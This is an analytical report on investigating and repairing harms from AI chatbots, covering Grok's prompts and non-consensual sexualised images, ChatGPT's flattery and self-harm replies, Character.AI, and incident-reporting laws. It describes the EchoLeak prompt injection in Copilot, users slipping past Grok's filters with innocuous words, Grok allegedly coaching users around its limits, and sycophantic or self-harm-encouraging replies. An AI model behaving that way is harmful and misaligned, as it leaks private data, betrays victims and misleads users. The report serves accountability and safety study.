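| The user's messages and the chatbot's replies | Whether the user tricked the model | The user and the company |
| System prompt | Whether an instruction encouraged the reply | The company, sometimes the public |
| Filter logs | Whether the filter read the reply and misjudged it | The company |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it had registered the user's distress | The company, sometimes the user in part |
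| Change log | When conversations began to get longer | The company, though it may announce major updates |
| Training and test records | Whether anybody had tested long conversations | The company |
| Rates of harm across conversations | Whether length matters at all | The company |

So outsiders have the records that show the most about the user, but few that show anything about the company. This probably helps explain why public discussion of an incident so often turns to what the user typed. Even the model's written reasoning can be misleading, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

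The last row goes beyond the framework, which mainly concerns single incidents. Investigators could not discover the effect of conversation length by reading one harmful conversation, even with a complete log. They would have to compare long and short conversations by the rate of bad replies. If a long conversation contains 100 times as many replies as a short one and goes wrong 100 times as often, the user has had more chances to receive a bad reply, but the safeguards have not weakened. The company would then need to make every reply safer.

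Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the assistant reveal private data. From public information, the team could name likely factors in each class, including weak filtering and the malicious email. They could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate without the logs and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

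Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation, and that some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Longer storage would help investigators but also expose more private conversations to leaks and misuse. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company removes their names. Ezell and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that companies keep complete logs for a limited period and extend it for risky uses or when an investigation begins.

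### Does fear of punishment hide the causes?

Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety". People who expect punishment are less open, so investigators find out less about what happened. Reason (1997) says that "blame and train" may leave the system as vulnerable as before but relieves anxiety because the organisation is seen to be doing something.

Many software companies hold blameless post-mortems, in which engineers describe what they did and knew at the time, and managers agree not to punish honest mistakes. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o was similar in that it mentioned the testers' doubts and the decision to launch but named nobody. Dekker's idea of a just culture is broader and does not abolish consequences. In his book of that name, he proposes asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it, instead of which rule somebody broke and what punishment they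 deserve.

Aviation provides some evidence that people report more problems when they are protected. American pilots can report problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A 2001 Danish law made reporting confidential and free of penalties, and air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the following year, compared with about 15 the year before. Errors are unlikely to have increased sixtyfold, so most had probably gone unreported. Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable, widely used system for near misses in AI.

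But more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and protection can distort what people report. In nine years of helicopter reports to the NASA system, violations of federal rules were by far the largest category. Researchers who studied them suspected that many pilots had reported to get immunity. If so, the figures are a poor measure of how common violations were.

*False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* describes medicine's long tradition of blaming individual clinicians, under which the profession still largely failed to deal with real wrongdoing. The article also lists compulsory root-cause analysis among the reforms that fell short of expectations. Neither finding isolates the effect of blame, but together they make it unlikely that a hospital or a chatbot company could become safe just by changing its attitude to blame.

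Critics of the no-blame approach worry that if "the system" failed, nobody has to answer for it. *No Blame No Gain* argues for a culture of responsibility in medicine. The worry is greater for powerful companies. Leveson's assumption of good intentions is reasonable for pilots, who share their passengers' danger and rarely gain from a crash. A chatbot company may earn money from the feature that causes the harm, and its managers bear little of the risk. Some companies also know of the danger in advance, as xAI did after campaigners warned it about sexualised deepfakes. An investigator who assumed that everyone in such a case merely lacked information would miss a cause.

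Much of this conflict disappears when protection for staff is separated from protection for the company. An engineer who admits to skipping a test can keep her job while the company publishes the finding, compensates the victim and pays a fine. Investigators need her honest account, and fear would keep her from giving it. The company, by contrast, has lawyers and can be required to hand over records. xAI did the reverse in February 2025, when it blamed an employee for Grok's edited prompt and defended its own system, which gave colleagues who read that less reason to admit their next mistake.

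### Public blame as a source of information

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose a use for the anger that follows an incident. They agree that an AI system cannot be responsible, and that blaming it can create an "accountability vacuum" in which no person answers for the harm and nothing changes. But they think investigators should treat such blame as a diagnostic signal, because it indicates where a product has failed people. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

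- Ignorance, as in "I don't know how it works", suggests that the company has explained too little.
- Diminished control, as in "I was ignored", suggests that the design has taken decisions away from people.
- Condemnation, as in "it should never allow that to happen", suggests that the product has crossed a moral line and needs firmer limits.

They made the proposal in an opinion article and did not test whether the three categories lead investigators to the right causes. Earlier incidents give it some support. While xAI was still threatening users, people who condemned Grok for undressing strangers were demanding a limit on the feature, and such a limit eventually stopped the pictures. The Copilot user who kept asking it to leave out emojis was complaining of diminished control. That complaint pointed to a simple failure to follow instructions, which Microsoft's explanation about crafted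 prompts did not address.

Complaints are much less reliable about motives and mechanisms. Claude's users were right in 2025 that its answers had got worse, but they could not have found the misdirected requests or the rounding mismatch from outside the company, and some suspected cost-cutting instead. Public anger also depends on publicity. The people harmed in the invented company's long conversations might never learn of one another, and three private complaints a month would look unrelated unless somebody inside the company compared them.

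## Do the underlying flaws get fixed?

On January 3, 2026, Elon Musk warned people who were using Grok to undress strangers in pictures, but he announced no change to Grok. xAI later told Canada's privacy regulator that it had already been investigating the pictures for six days by then. A company's public statements are therefore a poor guide to what its engineers are doing. To find out whether a flaw got fixed, we have to look at what the company changed and whether the failure came back. A later incident can look different from outside and still be a recurrence if it has the same contributing factors.

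### Grok's prompts

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI responded to Grok's "white genocide" answers of May 2025 by promising to publish its prompts, review every edit and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Grok was praising Hitler less than eight weeks later.

xAI may have kept the promise about review. By its own account, the harmful instructions of July came from an update to other code, so nobody had to get a prompt edit past a reviewer. The monitoring did not work well enough. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, so either the team was slow to notice the posts or it noticed them and took hours to stop the bot.

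The July incident repeated a flaw from the earlier one, though the two looked very different. In both, new instructions reached the public without passing a test that would have caught their effect. The measures taken in May had dealt only with who could edit the prompt.

Publishing the prompts had a more lasting effect. In November 2026, Virginia sued Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images and used the published instructions as evidence. The instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Publication let outsiders find a weak instruction, but it did not lead xAI to correct it in time. Other companies may conclude from the lawsuit that publishing prompts is risky.

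### Grok's pictures

The best record of what xAI and X changed is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), because the regulator obtained written answers from both companies. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. The trouble grew after December 23 and 24, 2025, when xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The companies told the regulator that "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

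The companies say they started their crisis protocol on December 28. On January 8 they blocked Grok's public account from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people and limited its image features to paying users. The public heard only about the second measure. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on January 9 that X users were being asked to subscribe, while the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. According to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Live Coverage*, paying users could still undress people in pictures at that point.

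X announced the technical block on January 14. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that the block covered paying users too, and that X said it would also stop Grok from making pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis where such pictures are illegal. The companies told the Canadian regulator that they extended the block to the separate app and website the same day.

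Some outside evidence supports the earlier date. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December. By January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10%. Most of the drop therefore came before X's announcement, although the restriction to paying users may explain part of it.

The claim about the separate app held up much worse. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, stating that the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On January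 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

That decline could easily be chance, since random variation would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Grok produced no such picture in 24 cases across both rounds, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave an error message, did not respond or made a picture of someone else. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined near-identical requests every time, so a stricter limit was technically possible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so their results can't show how Grok handled those requests.

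In a mid-January analysis, a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content it examined, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). This is weaker evidence of recurrence, because sexual pictures of invented people do not raise the same problem as pictures of a real person who objects.

X also acted against users. Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* reports that, according to India's government, X removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after the government complained. The researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour on January 5 and 6, so the number of posts removed might match a single hour's output. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over pictures of herself,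 xAI countersued and accused her of breaking its terms of service.

### What regulators found out about Grok

A Dutch court was the first to test the January repairs in a contested case. Offlimits, a nonprofit that works against online abuse, asked for an immediate ban. At the hearing on March 12, xAI's lawyers argued that stringent safeguards had been in place since January 20. The court found reasonable doubt about the companies' claim that they had made such pictures impossible (Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The judge accepted that X had done some work, but thought the evidence from Offlimits left it unclear whether the changes were effective (The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*).

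On March 26 the court banned Grok from undressing people in photographs if they live in the Netherlands, unless they explicitly consent. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) reads the ban as worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make illegal content.

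Canada's regulator reached a similar view of the repairs in June and also looked at how the companies had prepared. X and xAI argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, so the companies did not need the consent of the people shown. The regulator rejected this argument because the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

X told the regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator objected that it did not know the starting figure. Halving the peak rate that Oh measured would still leave more than 3,000 pictures an hour, and if the rate had already fallen far below that peak, halving it would change little. xAI supplied no figures for the separate app.

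The Canadian findings show gaps in both companies' risk assessments. X had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model, Aurora, but didn't add its replacement, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after release. xAI had never assessed Grok's public account separately, because it considered the account just another way to use existing features. But the account published each picture in the thread where somebody had asked for it, which made the harm much worse. xAI had foreseen that people could use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, without considering that large numbers of users might make them at once.

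The same gap appeared in Europe, where large platforms must report every year on the risks of their services. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One report also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were deliberately left out for the sake of speed and edginess. The reports alone cannot establish that motive, but together with the Canadian findings they make it likely that a missing step in release practice was a contributing factor.

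In its updated assessment, X claimed that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol, although the technical measures came more than ten days after the protocol began. A company that records an incident as a success has little reason to change how it prepares for the next one.

The regulator made five recommendations. X and xAI refused to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that the safeguards worked, but they committed to the other four, including an annual independent audit. They also described other fixes, such as better detection of requests to alter clothing and of images of minors. In its June 11 report, the regulator still could not call the complaint resolved because nobody had shown that these safeguards worked.

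Other authorities had not reached a decision by early December. The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). Vergnolle described the case as still pending on December 3, the week an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

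Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that it would test X and Grok using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed its case against X to illegal content, without making any findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one completed repair, though the fault had no direct connection with Grok. Ofcom discovered that accounts without a confirmed age could sometimes reach pornography on X and told the company, which immediately closed the gap. The repair suggests that X can move quickly when a regulator describes a specific technical fault, although such a fault is easier to fix than a habit of releasing features without assessing them.

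Reports of problems continued. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still on the platform. Old pictures can stay online after a generator stops making new ones, so this alone does not show that the block had failed. In their lawsuits of November 23, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make such pictures and even advised users on how to get around its limits (The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026)). No court has tested those claims. The company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, answered that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It had given nearly the same explanation almost eleven months earlier and had changed the product several times since.

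### ChatGPT after the rollback and the lawsuit

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI had no such test when it approved the April update, so the figure is some evidence that its testing had changed. But the result comes from OpenAI's own test, and it does not show which of the many differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 reduced the flattery.

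The rollback did not fix the separate weakness in ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards. In July 2025 a reporter documented ChatGPT giving users detailed instructions for self-mutilation and murder (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*). After Adam Raine's parents sued in August, OpenAI refined its models. In September it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. After an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, OpenAI also appointed eight experts to advise on users' well-being.

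By the time OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" in court that November, it had already changed some of the features his parents had criticised. The American rules on later repairs give a company reason both to deny liability and to repair the product.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of its new safeguards in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Its automated grader judged 91% of the updated model's answers acceptable in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that the model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where the company had admitted a weakness in August. These results are encouraging, but outsiders could not check the grader, and the results do not show what happens when a real teenager returns to the same subject for months.

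In December 2025, Aaronson and Moreno compared older and newer chatbots from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek by asking them, among other things, what protocol they follow when a user mentions self-harm. This doesn't test behaviour, because a chatbot can describe the right protocol and then fail to follow it, and the researchers acknowledge that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about their own systems. Their review of company websites is more relevant to repairs. None of the four companies stated there who was accountable for responsible AI, so an outsider who finds that a promised safeguard has failed does not know whose job it is to restore it.

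OpenAI's version for teenagers followed in August 2026, before eight more states sued the company. Common Sense Media then found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended. That finding concerns a newer product, and it is a reason not to assume that the good results of 2025 will last.

### Character.AI's repeated repairs

Character.AI announced safety measures before the conversations in Kentucky's complaint took place. In October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, the company announced changes to the models that minors used and a pop-up directing people to a suicide hotline. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026 and in October released passages that had been secret. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025. One chatbot allegedly advised a user worried about their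 weight to starve for a week or two, and another allegedly encouraged a user who was considering self-harm.

In March 2025 somebody also emailed Character.AI's help centre to report a chatbot that had suggested jumping off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had a written warning that the harmful behaviour had continued after its first measures. The complaint does not establish how common such replies were, what came before them or how old each user was, although it states that some were children. The missing context could matter because Character.AI's chatbots play roles, but it would not excuse a reply that encouraged a real person to hurt themselves.

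The company made a much larger change in late 2025, when it stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This could prevent many kinds of harm to children, including kinds that no filter was designed to catch. But it depends on the company identifying minors correctly, and it does not make the characters safer for adults.

Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and could not. One person's attempt is weak evidence when the failure is rare. If a chatbot gave such a reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, someone who had 20 conversations would have about a 2% chance of seeing one.

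Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the sale, the company said the service would keep running and users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

A sale like this can separate a product from the people who know why it failed. The buyer may keep the restrictions on minors without knowing which incidents led to them, and later remove those restrictions to speed growth. Excluding minors' data from the sale protects their privacy, but those conversations are the best record of how the chatbots responded to them, so it matters whether the courts preserve a copy.

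### What can these cases prove?

| Sequence | Cause the company named | Main measures | Who pressed for them | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompts, 2025 | An unauthorised edit, then an accidental update | Review, monitoring, published prompts | Users and journalists | Yes, by another route |
| Grok's pictures, 2025–26 | Users | Limit to paying users, technical blocks, better filters | Victims, governments, courts | Much less in public, often in private tests in January, disputed since |
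| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | The company's own decision | Rollback, tests for flattery | Users | Less in OpenAI's test of GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT and self-harm, 2025–26 | The user's "misuse", in court | Parental controls, refined models, teenagers' version | Families, a federal agency, states | Less in OpenAI's tests, gaps in the teenagers' version |
| Character.AI, 2024–26 | None, settled before trial | Pop-up, changed models, end of open-ended chats for minors | Families and states | Allegedly yes in 2025, not in one small test in 2026 |

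The explanation a company gave does not predict these outcomes well. OpenAI and xAI both blamed users while repairing their products. Candour did not reliably prevent repeat failures. Anthropic promised continuous quality tests in September 2025, yet the following spring its tests again missed a decline that users noticed, this time in Claude Code. OpenAI was candid about the flattery, but a badly chosen reward later produced the goblins.

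Candour may still make a difference, but its effect is hard to isolate in these cases. The companies were most open about mild, reversible failures, which are also easier to fix. They also faced different amounts of pressure. Several governments acted at once over Grok's pictures, while complaints about flattery came mostly from users, and none of these cases shows what xAI would have done without the threat of being blocked. Publicity can push a company to fix a flaw, but it also leads reporters to check for the flaw afterwards, so recurrences of famous failures are more likely to be recorded. Companies also replace their models every few months, and a new model may accidentally remove an old weakness or bring it back.

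Five sequences are also too few to show whether candid explanations are linked to lasting repairs. If two of the five explanations had been candid and the same two sequences had ended in a lasting repair, that perfect match would still occur by chance one time in ten, and the actual match is much weaker. The sequences are not independent either, since two concern Grok and two concern ChatGPT.

Comparing incidents at the same company removes some of these differences. OpenAI accepted fault for the flattery and denied liability for Adam's death, yet it changed its product both times. This suggests its public position did not determine whether it made changes. But a death has legal consequences that flattery alone usually lacks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of candour.

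### How to tell a patch from a lasting repair

A patch stops one behaviour, such as editing a photograph when a request contains the word "bikini". A deeper repair changes how the company trains, tests or releases its models, so it should also prevent failures that nobody has reported yet. It can take weeks for people outside the company to tell which kind of fix it made.

Testers can tell to some extent whether a repair blocks familiar phrases or responds to the purpose of a request by varying the wording. In an invented example, they collect 100 requests that people used to undress strangers and write 100 new ones with the same purpose but different wording. Before the repair, 80 of each set succeed. If 5 of the old requests and 70 of the new ones succeed afterwards, the company has mostly blocked familiar phrases. If only 5 of each succeed, the safeguard responds to the purpose. The users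 who wrote "paint" and "floss" show why the new wording matters. Testers would also need to try every way of reaching the model, because Grok's public account improved while its private chats kept producing the pictures.

A low rate in the next model would be stronger evidence, especially if the company had not added another block just before the test, but outsiders still could not tell whether the company had changed its training or had simply been lucky with a new model. To tell, they would need dated internal records, such as a risk assessment completed before a launch. For OpenAI, the most convincing document would show that testers' doubts had delayed a release, as the company had promised they could. For xAI, it would be a log showing that every change to what Grok reads, including changes to the surrounding code, had gone through the same tests before release.

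The audits that X and xAI accepted in Canada could provide some of this evidence if they report the number of attempts and the success rate for each version of Grok. A count of removed posts or suspended accounts would measure the company's effort, but not how often the chatbot still complied.

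## Would mandatory reporting produce better explanations?

No incident-reporting law required OpenAI to explain in May 2025 why ChatGPT had begun to flatter people, or xAI to explain two months later why Grok had praised Hitler. The European Union, California and New York have since introduced reporting requirements. Such requirements can improve an explanation by setting a deadline, a list of questions and a penalty for misleading answers. But most of these laws are meant for other dangers, and few chatbot incidents fall under them.

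### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems and another for the models inside them. Both depend on the term "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
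- serious harm to property or the environment

The reporting duty for AI systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It does not usually cover a general assistant or companion chatbot. The company must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption to critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the causes. This rule would be useful for chatbots because editing a system prompt takes minutes and can remove the evidence.

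Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed most other rules for high-risk systems, including the main rules on which systems count as high-risk, to December 2, 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Authorities will struggle to enforce Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, before the classification rules apply.

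The reporting duty for models matters more for chatbots. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The July amendments did not defer it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

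The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote. Developers may comply with the Act in other ways, and following the Code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Companies send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). They have to describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the corrective action, and include a root-cause analysis.

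The Code's wording on root causes is narrower than the term suggests. The analysis has to cover the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These are the causes closest to the harm, so a company could write that a filter had missed the danger in a long conversation and leave out that nobody was required to test the filter in long conversations. Ezell and colleagues complained that an earlier draft did not explain how to conduct a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final Code still leaves the method largely to the company.

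### American laws for catastrophes and companions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
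- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" here means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, but it does not have to name a cause.

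New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but it would not cover most chatbot harm. It uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version had its own definition, tied to the risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which would also have left out most chatbot harm.

California's other law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for customer service. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow.

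A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI defended itself against the Raines by pointing out that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. Those referrals would all count toward the company's yearly total, which would omit the answers his parents complain about. If the total doubled, it could mean that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress or that it had more users in distress.

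### Three harms under these rules

The table shows how the laws would apply to three invented cases. In each case, the company's model is large enough to be covered by every law, and the people affected live in Europe, California and New York.

| Harm | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies after months of long conversations | Reportable to the AI Office if the model contributed | No report of the death; referrals count in a yearly total | Not reportable | Yearly totals of referrals |
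| A support bot invents a refund policy | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Nothing |
| A chatbot publishes hateful posts for hours | Arguable, as a breach of fundamental rights | Not reportable | Not reportable | The posts, but no report |

In the first case, the company's view of the cause affects whether it reports at all. OpenAI has questioned in court whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. A company that took the same position about a death in Europe could conclude that it had nothing to report. The Act makes that conclusion harder to reach because it includes indirect causes. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance also treats serious psychological conditions as serious harm to health, so a psychosis caused by a chatbot could count too. But the AI Office would have to hear about the case from somebody else before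 it could challenge the company's decision not to report.

The refund policy falls outside every law even if it costs a lot of people money. Suppose 4,000 customers each lose $650, about what Air Canada's chatbot cost Jake Moffatt. The total is $2.6 million, but no single loss is serious. Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement". The definition quoted by the European Commission (2025) includes an unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. A false refund rule might fit that definition, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and a refund bot is not one.

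The hateful posts are the hardest to classify. A regulator could argue that they violated people's right not to suffer discrimination, and the company could answer that they were offensive but breached no specific obligation. When the definition is this uncertain, a company that fears bad publicity will tend to choose the reading that doesn't require a report.

Even a reportable incident would probably stay out of public view, so other developers would learn little from it. The European rules do not require companies to publish their reports. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

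### Who writes the explanation?

In a mandatory report, the company still explains its own incident. The draft form for high-risk systems, *Reporting Template* (2025), reserves a section of the final report for the provider's evaluation of possible root causes. If the company writes that "the user circumvented our safeguards," the regulator gets the same claim that journalists would have, though the company may face a fine for misleading the authorities.

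The reporting timetable may improve explanations more than the questions do. A company's first public statement is often its worst, and the company may then feel obliged to defend it. Under the Code, the first report is explicitly provisional, and the company has to revisit it every four weeks. Microsoft changed its account of Tay within a day, and Anthropic needed weeks to disentangle three faults in Claude. New York's 72-hour deadline allows enough time to issue a warning but often too little to find the cause.

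Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form that would make it harder to pass off a guess as a finding. In one field, reporters describe what the system did and are instructed to avoid causal explanations. In another, they list suspected contributing factors, which include organisational context and gaps in governance as well as user behaviour. They also mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. The OECD monitor recorded as fact Microsoft's explanation that "crafted prompts" led to Copilot's cruel replies. If Microsoft had used such a form, later readers could have seen that this explanation was a suspicion.

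The same form has separate fields for affected users and non-users. Sidhu and colleagues criticise the Commission's approach for focusing on users. The women Grok undressed in images had not asked it for anything, so a company could fill in a form focused on users accurately and still leave out most of the victims.

A company could still tick only "user behaviour". A better form makes the omission visible, but somebody has to notice it and ask the company for more information.

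### Incidents that the company has not noticed

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. In a cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were engineering failures, and some of the people may have worked for the company, so the share could be quite different for harmful conversations. It could easily be higher, because a server that stops responding sets off an alarm, while a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a delusion may look like one with a satisfied customer. Yet when Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers, they found that only six explicitly described channels for reporting problems.

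Near misses are another gap, and some researchers want companies to report them too. In the root-cause example, the invented company's chatbot writes about 14 harmful replies a month, and its filter stops 11. A law limited to actual harm would produce three reports a month. If the company also reported the 11 near misses, a regulator could see that the filter stops nine in ten harmful replies in short conversations but only half in long ones, which would show where the fault is. The objection is volume, since a service with a billion conversations a month and the same rates would file almost 140,000 reports a month. Companies could instead report rates for each kind of conversation and describe individually only the cases that hurt somebody.

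Outsiders can supply some of the information a company misses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that many researchers did not know where to send a report. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper also found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models.

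After consulting 49 experts, they built a single form to replace this duplication. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual material about children. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. If child sexual abuse material is involved, the process stops and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

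Mandatory reporting to an independent database could help outsiders prove when a company was warned about a problem. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, for example, cites a warning emailed to the company's help centre. If a copy had also gone to an independent database, outsiders could have checked its date, and it would have been harder to argue later that nobody had foreseen the problem. It could also have alerted other companion services.

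However, an outsider can usually show what a chatbot did and how to reproduce it, but not why it happened. Longpre and colleagues also describe their system as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, so a report sent through it would not fulfil a company's duties under the AI Act. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

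### Public, confidential or independent?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The goal largely determines how open the reports should be. If the aim is to help other developers, those developers need access to the reports. If the aim is to learn what staff knew, confidentiality helps, as it has with pilots' reports in aviation. If the aim is to hold a company to account, neither a carefully worded public report nor a confidential one is enough.

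Companies tend to write public reports defensively because claimants' lawyers read them too. The Commission has tried to reduce the fear of liability by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company in its dealings with the Commission, but it does not bind an American court. A company would still rather write "a safeguard did not perform as expected" than "we had never tested it".

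Confidential reports remove some of that pressure, and regulators could share the lessons without naming the companies. But a confidential system also protects a company that keeps reporting the same failure, because the public would not learn, for example, that this month's faulty update was its fourth.

A company no longer controls the explanation of an incident when independent investigators have access to its internal information. Canada's privacy regulator, for example, found that xAI had rated the risk of sexualised deepfakes as "low", which the company had not mentioned when it blamed users.

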